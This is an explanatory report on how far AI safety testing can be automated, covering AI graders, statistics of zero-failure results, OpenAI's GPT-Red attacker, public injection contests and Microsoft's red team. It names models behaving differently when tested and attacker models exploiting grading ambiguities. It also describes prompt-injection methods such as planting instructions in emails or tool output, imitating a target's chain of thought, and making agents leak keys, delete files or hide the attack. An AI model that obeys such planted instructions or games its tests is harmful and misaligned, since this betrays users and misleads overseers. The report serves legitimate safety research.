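# How far AI safety should rely on automated testing, and who decides

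## Automated safety tests and the human work they can replace

AI safety testing checks an AI system for behaviour that could hurt people, such as giving out instructions for a weapon, leaking private data or obeying a stranger's command. Developers use the results to decide whether a system is fit for release. They increasingly hand this work to other AI systems, because people cannot test as much or as quickly. In automated safety testing, software, often another AI model, writes the test inputs, grades the results, or both.

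How far anyone should rely on such tests depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether a person or a machine does the testing, whether the tester is independent of the developer, and who is accountable for the decision that follows. For example, an external evaluator (a person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's tests) may use only software, while a developer may employ many human testers who have no say in the release.

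### Red teaming, benchmarks and AI graders

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find weaknesses before others do. If the system refuses a request, a red teamer might recast the request as fiction or translate it. Against an AI agent that reads email or web pages, the red teamer might try prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the material the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user. In automated red teaming, an AI model or program invents and runs the attacks, as OpenAI's GPT-Red does. PAIR, one published method, repeats a loop in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model responds, a grader scores the response, and the attacker uses the score to rewrite the prompt.

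A benchmark evaluation is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run the same way on each model. AdvBench, a widely cited example, has 520 prompts. Because the tasks stay the same, a developer can compare two models, or two versions of one model. Red teaming uses attacks that adapt to the target, which makes its results somewhat less comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", because one harmful response is enough to show that the failure can happen. Testers also use red teaming to calculate an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, that produce the failure they are looking for. A claim about this rate needs much more support than a claim that the failure can happen.

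Someone or something must decide which responses count as failures. An AI grader is a model that judges another model's responses, usually by following written criteria. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a grader score each response out of ten and counted a score of six or more as a successful attack.

### Six tasks inside one test

A safety test has six tasks: deciding what counts as harm, writing attacks, running them, grading the results, interpreting them, and deciding on release. A developer can automate any one of these and leave the others to people.

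Automating the definition of harm means letting a model draft the list of forbidden behaviours or turn a written policy into test cases. Mistakes here carry through to every later stage. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that another research team had built from the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activity, only one called for an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The earlier team had reported success rates above 80% in that category on two OpenAI models and had treated this as a breach of the company's ban. A model could have drafted those prompts in seconds and checked them against the policy too, but whoever is responsible for the system still has to decide what the policy should forbid.

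Researchers have heavily automated the writing of attacks. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and classed 190 as automated and 38 as manual. But people write the instructions that an attacker model works from. To measure how much those instructions matter, the team took five real instruction sheets and had a model revise each one for three areas of harm at three levels of detail. The same attacker model then wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the team ran them all against five target models. Attacks based on sheets with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, against 14.4% for sheets without them. Attacks based on sheets that defined the harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, against 18.7% for sheets that did not. These two comparisons are weak evidence of cause, since the examples and definitions came from particular sheets that also differed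 in other ways. The team did vary the area of harm deliberately, and changing it shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

An automated attacker given instructions about physical harm therefore provides little evidence about psychological harm. It also needs seed examples and principles to work from. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that in fields with no existing data or templates, human experts have to supply these before a tool can take over.

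Running the attacks is the easiest task to automate. A script sends each prompt to the target and stores the response. A person still chooses the settings, and the number of tries can affect the result more than anything else. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, and the script tries it 392 times and counts any single success, the prompt has a 98% chance of being recorded as successful. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which the rival method got one response per prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried plain requests 50 times each at a high randomness setting, with no attack technique, 83% of the requests succeeded against one of Meta's Llama 2 models.

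Automated grading ranges from searching for stock phrases to using a panel of AI graders. Researchers usually automate grading because there are many responses to grade. The experiment on instruction sheets yielded more than 20,000 valid responses, too many for the researchers to read.

Interpreting test results is harder to automate than it looks. Software can sort failures into groups, compute margins of error and draft a summary, but a correct calculation can still mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two systems that each fail half the time. One grader scores both with 80% accuracy, but it leans towards false alarms on the first system and misses on the second. The measured failure rates average 60% and 46%, so the second system looks safer. Only someone who had checked the grader separately on each system would know that the grader caused the difference. Outsiders can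 seldom make even simpler checks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials.

Automating the release decision means shipping any model whose score falls below a threshold. The threshold already contains a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards an unsafe release as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, a clean test must shift those odds a hundredfold. If an unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator needs 9,204.

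When a developer says it keeps a person at this point, it may mean human review or sign-off. In human review, a person who can change or stop the decision examines it. In sign-off, a named person approves the decision on record and is accountable for it. Sign-off without review lets the public know whom to blame, but it doesn't add a check on the decision.

The share of testing that is automated therefore depends on what is counted. In the experiment on instruction sheets, models wrote and graded every attack, so the share was 100% by volume. It was closer to half by task, since people chose the harms, set the pass mark and interpreted the results. Counting staff hours, or the decisions that a person had the power to reverse, would give other figures. A developer that describes its testing as 95% automated discloses very little unless it says what the 95% is a share of.

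### A worked example of grader error

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 automated attacks on a model and, unknown to the developer, 50 succeed. The developer's AI grader catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. With rounding, these invented figures give the following result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless responses | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |
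| Total | about 145 | about 9,855 | 10,000 |

Fewer than a third of the flags are real. The grader is not especially bad; failures are rare, and 1% of 9,950 is a bigger number than 90% of 50. Taken at face value, the flags put the attack success rate at 1.45%, nearly three times the true 0.5%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation:

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless responses flagged × (1 − true rate))

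Here that is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995, or 0.01445.

People then read the 145 flagged responses. If they resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, they discard the false alarms and confirm the 45 real failures. The reported failure rate falls to 0.45%. However careful this review is, it cannot find the five failures that were never flagged. If the worst failure of the run is among those five, the developer will release the model without knowing about it.

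Nobody knows which unflagged responses are misses, so people have to read them at random to find one. If they read a fraction f of the roughly 9,855 unflagged responses, the chance that they see none of the five misses is about (1 − f)⁵. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that chance must fall to 0.05, so f must be about 0.45, or about 4,400 responses. Even then they should expect to find two of the five, perhaps three. The extra reading also cuts the share of responses that only a machine has examined from over 98% to about 55%, though the attacks and the grader are the same.

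Estimating how many failures there are takes less work than finding each one. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) have people label a small sample, then compare those labels with the grader's to measure its two error rates. They use these rates to adjust the pass mark for the grader's count on a much larger set, with a margin for uncertainty in the rates. If the grader is good enough, this detects a safe model more reliably than the small human sample could alone. Their main illustration tests whether a model fails less than 25% of the time, but rarer failures are harder to estimate. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 responses would hold about five real failures and ten false alarms. Chance variation in the number of false alarms could alone put the corrected rate anywhere from zero to about 1.2%.

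Some real graders do worse than the one in the worked example. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) covers 5,000 grading decisions, 146 of them on cases that humans had labelled harmful. The grader missed 76 of the 146, more than half, and raised 233 false alarms. About 94% of its decisions were correct, but fewer than a quarter of its flags were. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a stronger grader missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms on 270 responses that experts had also labelled. The paper gives its false negative rate as 9.6%, which is a share of all 270 responses. The 90% in the worked example is a share of actual violations, and the paper's other figures imply that this grader missed about 13% of those.

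The reliability of AI graders depends heavily on which grader is used and what it is asked. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, compared AI graders with the consensus of human annotators. A committee of graders caught 95% of the compromises that people had identified, while a single weaker model caught 60%. Whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction is a fairly straightforward question. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues tested six graders on less straightforward ones in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the graders scored 0.60 when judging whether English responses to overtly harmful requests were safe. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, they scored −0.04, even though raw agreement, which can be high when one label dominates,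 was 74%.

The failures that AI graders miss also tend to be similar. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how national AI safety institutes and other government bodies compared an AI grader with human annotators in ten languages. The grader and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, which the grader often passed as acceptable. A developer who relies on such a grader to test a model that often responds this way could miss the same failure hundreds of times.

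### What a clean result proves

Automated tests often find no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically return none, and adds that "zero is not a rate". A result of zero does give an upper limit on the true rate. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

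The rule has long been used in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they had not yet seen a disaster in a given procedure, and stated it for samples larger than 30. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI tests. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the rule puts the rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. These limits are useful, but a rate of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 failures in a million such requests. In the worked example, people who read 1,000 unflagged responses and found no misses could conclude only that there were at most about 30 among all the unflagged responses, when the true number was five.

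The limit also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches 60%, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. The tests must also be independent, but test prompts often come in families built from one template. Kaur shows that for families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 between members, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one, so 10,000 attacks provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. Adaptive attacks reduce the effective sample much further, because a hundred probes from one expert, each shaped by the response to the last, count as a single trial.

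Most importantly, the rule covers only the kinds of attack tried. A clean result on one mix of prompts places no limit on the failure rate for a different mix, unless someone can show that the two are alike. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that ordinary queries are not attacks and that no large public collection of real attacks exists. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If it does, a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

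### The limits of human and machine testers

The arguments against leaving all this work to people are mostly practical. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, describe manual red teaming as slow, costly, hard to scale and prone to inconsistency. On the criteria tested in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another in 88.9% of cases, and an AI grader agreed with them almost as often, in 86.7%. Annotators in the ten-language exercise sometimes changed their judgment when they saw the same prompt again. Human attackers also vary in skill, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open contests draw everyone from experts to beginners, which makes the average entrant a poor benchmark for an automated attacker. The work is also unpleasant. Feffer and colleagues had to read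 accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm to check their machine's output.

When two people disagree about a response, their disagreement is at least a warning, but AI graders can agree and all be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes, especially models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing graders from several companies may not help, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same one. The earlier paper relies largely on multiple-choice questions and the later one on judgments between responses, which are closer to what a grader does in a safety test. The committee in *INFUSE* did track human opinion closely, but confirming this required three people to label 219 items without seeing the graders' verdicts.

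Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Few human teams could write and read that many for every new model, but software can. However, automated tests measure only what their instructions specify, and they give the same clean result whether the failure is absent or the attacker and the grader both overlook it.

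## OpenAI's GPT-Red: automated attackers compared with human ones

GPT-Red is an AI model that OpenAI trained to break its other models, mainly by prompt injection. It is the strongest published case for automated red teaming, because OpenAI reports that it finds more failures than people do. In its July 2026 announcement, *GPT-Red*, OpenAI also argues that people cannot supply enough attacks, of enough kinds, to train a model to resist new ones. Earlier automated attackers could produce many attacks, but OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that they tended to repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that failed.

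### How OpenAI trained the attacker

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper behind the announcement, describe a method called self-play. An attacker model and a group of defender models train against each other by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training system picks a scenario, made up of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defender models.
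2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the output of a tool such as a web search. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete files or send a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them. It then submits one, and only that one counts.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
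5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The system scores both sides. The attacker earns a reward if its attack was valid and achieved the goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Both models update in the direction of whatever earned them a reward.

The defender has to finish its task because a model that refused to do anything would be safe from injection but useless. Similarly, the validity check in step 4 keeps the attacker from learning to win by cheating.

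The attacks vary because the attacker trains against a group of defenders. In early runs with a single defender, it often settled on one narrow class of attack. With several defenders, it did better by looking for each one's particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine defenders, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on them, which suggests that the attacker had tailored its attacks to particular defenders.

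GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a commercial GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

### The comparison with human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest. For three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by planting instructions in emails, code files and web pages that AI agents were about to read. In each of the 41 scenarios, the goal was to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read so that the user would miss a deadline. In most scenarios, the agent's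 final message also had to hide what had happened. The contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On OpenAI's copy, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it could not have learned the solutions in advance.

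It is unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI's announcement calls it a share of scenarios, but it is too low to be the share that the contestants broke as a group, unless OpenAI's copy used different scenarios or grading. Dziemian and colleagues report that contestants together broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Their benchmark, built from the contest, contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 on at least 13 scenarios. Wallace and colleagues call the measure an "average" attack success rate, so it may be the success rate of a typical human-written attack.

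Another result fits that reading. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, succeeded about as often as the human attacks did when it had to write a single attack without testing it on the target. It did much better once it could query the target repeatedly, and GPT-Red, which could also do this, did better still. Some of the gap between 84% and 13% therefore probably comes from the chance to test and revise. The contestants had that chance too, but an average over their attacks would hide its effect.

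OpenAI did not match attempts, time or incentives between GPT-Red and the human attackers, whose results came from the earlier contest. Contestants could switch freely among anonymised models, and GPT-5.1, which joined only for the second main wave, drew fewer attempts than any other. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and many of the rest took part only occasionally. The contestants worked for prizes over three weeks, but Wallace and colleagues do not report how long GPT-Red ran or what it cost. GPT-Red's query tool can also return the probabilities behind the target's words, which the contestants did not have.

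The rule for success may also have differed. Against the most resistant models in the contest, more than half of the attacks that produced the harmful action still failed, because the agent's final message revealed the attack or missed some other requirement. OpenAI does not say whether its copy of the contest kept the requirements for the final message. If they applied only to the human attacks, they alone could account for a twofold or larger difference in success rates. A similar mismatch occurred in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where human entrants in an earlier contest had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's.

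None of this makes it likely that people would have won a fair contest, since GPT-Red's 84% is far above even the 35% floor for the contestants as a group. But the result supports only the claim that GPT-Red writes much better attacks than the typical human entrant when the scenario and goal are fixed and there are many chances to test. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that GPT-Red is not "universally better than human red-teamers", since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

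A matched trial of GPT-Red and human attackers would be fairly easy to arrange. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran the arena again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. OpenAI could enter GPT-Red under the contest's rules, with the same cap on queries for everyone. NIST, the US standards agency, values such contests because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target, which a fixed benchmark cannot do.

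### Attacks outside the arena

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, a working AI agent built by Andon Labs. Vendy runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy, a close simulation to practise on and three goals. GPT-Red then achieved all three against the live agent. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. This was only one system, and few attackers would have such a good simulation, but the test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real product, which the arena could not show.

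In a second test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

OpenAI also credits GPT-Red with a new class of attack. Many models write out working notes, called a chain of thought, before they respond. An early version of GPT-Red learned to plant text that imitates those notes, so that the target mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. However, when Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contestants' attacks into 27 strategies, the one with the highest success rate used the same idea. Some people were therefore using it by the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence that machines find attacks that people miss.

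### An earlier study of scripts and people

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, had reached a similar conclusion about automation with a quite different study design. They analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a free platform where people try to extract secrets from AI systems or make them misbehave. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

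The automation in these sessions was more modest than GPT-Red. A person usually wrote a script that sent many variations of an attack, so a human had chosen the strategy. Users chose their own method, and those who could write a script may have been more skilled or determined. The average automated session had 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for the average manual one. Mulla and colleagues also used the number of requests to classify sessions, counting any with more than 1,000 as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who tried three prompts and gave up therefore counted as a failure of the manual method. The data cannot separate the benefit of automation from the benefit of trying more often.

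The study recommends that people devise the strategy and software carry it out. Its figures do not clearly support this, since users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. Selection may again explain the gap, if people turned to a script after failing by hand.

People's main advantage was speed. The median successful manual solution took 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for an automated one. Mulla and colleagues describe this as about 5.2 times faster, although their medians imply nearly eight. In one case, a user asked a chatbot to set a riddle and write out only the answer, and got the secret on the twelfth request. In another, a script needed 614 attempts to get at a hidden database table, and succeeded with a slightly misspelled table name. The comparison overstates people's speed advantage, as Mulla and colleagues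 acknowledge, because people rarely write scripts for puzzles they can solve by hand in two minutes.

The study also suggests that people are better at challenges that call for creative reasoning, but the evidence for this is thin. On a challenge called "librarian", 41% of users who worked manually succeeded, compared with 25% of those who automated it, but only about four users had automated it. People were also faster on one of the challenges classed as systematic exploration, where automation should have worked best.

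### How well GPT-5.6 resists attack

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in July 2026 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, in which the attack comes from the user's own message, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best commercial model from four months earlier. OpenAI had probably trained that earlier model against a forerunner of GPT-Red, so the sixfold fall doesn't measure the difference between training with and without an automated attacker. OpenAI also reports that Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

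The failure rate depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. OpenAI's safety report on the release, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), includes results on a set of known attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the rates for indirect injections, which reach the model through material such as emails and web pages. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* gives a figure for GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% of which had worked on an older GPT-5.

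| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | 0% | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's direct injections (Sol) | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections (Sol) | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Known attacks on search and function calling (Sol) | 9% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% | The Next Web |
| Attacks and scenarios kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% | Wallace and colleagues |

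OpenAI chose the attacks behind the higher figures because they were hard, so those figures overstate the risk from an average attack. OpenAI also ran the arena tests without the safeguards it adds to the model in its products.

The 84% and the 0.05% measure different things, so they can't be read as before and after. The 84% is for indirect attacks on GPT-5.1 and, by OpenAI's account, counts scenarios, while the 0.05% is for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 and counts successes per query. The closest match to the 84% is the 3.77%, but that is also a rate per query. At that rate, an attacker making 20 independent queries would succeed at least once 54% of the time, though real queries are not independent and attacks may never succeed in some scenarios.

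### From GPT-Red to a rule about testing

People set the goals and the rules for success in GPT-Red, as they do in other automated tests. They decided that leaking a key or deleting a directory counts as harm, which parts of a scenario an attacker can touch, and what makes an attack valid. GPT-Red searches very well within those limits, but discovering a new kind of harm is a different task, and human red teams have a longer record at it. This is one reason for a regulator not to conclude from these results that developers can replace human red teams with automated attackers.

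Automatic scoring can also reward the wrong thing. In one training task, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked in Chinese for a response in Chinese, and the Chinese characters triggered the automatic check, though few people would call that a safety failure. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploit such ambiguities. OpenAI later revised the grading for its published tests to make these tricks harder.

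A second difficulty is that the 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker that helped to train the model. To limit this problem, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and kept whole groups of tasks, including all agentic coding, out of the training. But GPT-Red still wrote most of the attacks in these tests. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model trained on a limited set of attacks can learn their patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. GPT-Red's attacks are far more varied than older sets, which reduces the problem, but measuring by how much would require tests with a different attacker.

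OpenAI has good reason to keep GPT-Red internal, because a public release would give criminals a powerful tool. This means outsiders cannot run it or reproduce the 84% and 0.05% figures, so a regulator who accepted them as proof of safety would be relying on the developer's word. Outsiders can still attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods.

Some did so before the release, in separate testing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for them automatically, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. The best jailbreak from this search let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with all the safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened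 the safeguards, its success rate fell to zero.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find more like them. The institute had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its safety classifiers, so its speed does not prove that outsiders are better than machines at finding jailbreaks. It also does not prove that people are better, because OpenAI does not say how far the institute automated its work, and the four private firms that also tested the safeguards combined expert testers with automated methods. The case does show that a developer's very large automated search can miss serious weaknesses that independent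 testers then find.

OpenAI plans to expand automated attacks "alongside human and third-party red-teaming", other safeguards and monitoring after release. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* reported that when OpenAI previewed the model in June, it also brought in outside experts to try creative attacks that automated systems might miss.

The technical paper is less specific about what those people are for. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and jailbreaks, and they plan to train it more on all three. Apart from the footnote about new scenarios and classes of attack, they name nothing that requires a human attacker. A regulator who wanted to reserve some kinds of testing for people would need other evidence to decide which ones.

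## Human red teams at Microsoft and DEF CON

The fullest published case for keeping people in red teaming comes from Microsoft, which set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations the team ran between 2021 and October 2024, covering over 100 models and applications. The team uses automated tools heavily, but the paper warns against adopting them to remove people from the work.

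### Microsoft's hundred products

The team starts each operation with the harm a system could do in real use, then works backwards to how it could happen. It records the system, the kind of person the testers are imitating, the techniques used, the weakness those techniques exploit, and the effect. The person may be a scammer, or an ordinary user who triggers a harmful response by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the accidental case is probably worse, although most safety research assumes an attacker.

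The paper describes five operations in detail. In one, a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when testers wrote the instructions across a picture. In another, testers used prompts to bypass a language model's safeguards and connected it to speech software, producing a system that could try to scam someone in a spoken conversation. A third operation examined how a chatbot responds to people in distress, including those who have lost a loved one or intend to harm themselves. In a fourth, testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In the fifth, testers found a conventional security flaw in a video application, where an outdated component could let an attacker reach internal systems.

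Software could do much of this. Once someone has thought of overlaying instructions on an image, a script can repeat the attack thousands of times, and programs that detect outdated components existed before generative AI. People mattered most in the first of the six testing tasks, deciding what counts as harm. Someone had to suspect that a scammer could use a model's persuasiveness, or that it matters who an image generator depicts as the boss. Benchmarks are little help with new harms because they measure harms that someone has already defined.

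Bullwinkel and colleagues give three further reasons for human judgment, the first of which is subject expertise. They find that AI graders work well on simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. In several operations, the team had to ask specialists about responses that neither its own members nor a model could assess.

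Microsoft's red team also argues that testers need to know the language and culture of the people who will use a system, because most training data and safety tests are in English and ideas of harm vary between societies. The team's own results partly weaken this argument. When it tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, although their safety training had been only in English. The paper leaves open whether this holds for languages with less training data.

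The third reason is that human testers can judge emotional effects by asking questions such as "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" The paper maintains that only people can assess the full range of interactions users might have with a system. Microsoft's testers are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for conversations with distressed users, including examples of acceptable and risky responses. An AI grader would need much the same guidelines, so writing them could make some later human work unnecessary.

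All this is expert testimony from the team that tested one company's products. The team chose which five operations to describe, and the paper does not include separate counts of the failures found by hand and by tools. It therefore cannot show that people found failures that software would have missed.

### What Microsoft automates

Microsoft's main tool is PyRIT, a free toolkit for red teams. It supplies prompts, rewrites them (for example in another encoding), runs published attack methods such as PAIR, and scores the responses. PyRIT can also continue a conversation, choosing its next message based on the last response's score, according to ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems*. ITPro also reported that Microsoft did not consider PyRIT a "replacement" for manual red teaming. But Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the number of products had already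 made fully manual testing impractical.

By 2026 Microsoft was also automating what happens after a person finds a problem. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents two more free tools. PyRIT helps security researchers attack a finished system, while RAMPART lets engineers test an AI agent as they build it. Engineers can turn a red team's finding into a test that runs every time the software changes, so they will notice if the same fault returns. In CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the red team, said that in one case RAMPART helped cut a week of manual work to hours. The work involved reproducing a reported vulnerability, finding variants of it, and fixing and retesting them.

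These tests still depend on human choices. Because a model may respond differently each time, RAMPART can run a test repeatedly and apply a rule such as "safe in at least 80 percent of runs". Under that rule, an agent that misbehaves 30% of the time has a 38% chance of passing with ten runs and about a 2% chance with 100. Someone must decide how many runs to pay for, and whether one failure in five is tolerable for the action being tested.

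Clarity extends automation further into work that the 2025 paper treated as a job for people. Before engineers write any code, several AI models independently suggest how the planned product could fail, looking at security, human factors and other angles. The team then works through the suggestions. Microsoft's announcement does not compare these suggestions with those experienced people would list, so it is unclear how much of the job Clarity can do.

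Microsoft has meanwhile been looking for more people. In July 2026, its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists in particular languages, cultures and technical fields. The company now calls outside expertise essential "in many cases". The unrestricted funding gives the labs some independence, but the announcement contains no findings from them.

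Even a well-funded human team has to choose what to test. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 red-team operations in 2025 and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. The two periods only partly overlap, and one operation can cover several products, but the red team probably examined a small share of what Microsoft reviewed.

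### Reports graded by hand at DEF CON

Human testing also happens outside companies, including at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the conference's second Generative Red Team exercise, which they helped run in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

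A flaw meant behaviour that significantly contradicted the model card, a document describing what a model is for and how its safeguards should work. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious to be true. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to cause a failure. This was a higher standard than at the previous year's event, which had focused on single prompts that produced a bad response.

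Most participants talked to OLMo through a web page, collected the prompts and responses, and wrote a report arguing that these contradicted OLMo's model card. They then submitted the report to Bugcrowd, a platform that pays people for finding software bugs, where judges could send it back with questions. The system logged every prompt, so participants could not hide the attempts in which OLMo had behaved well.

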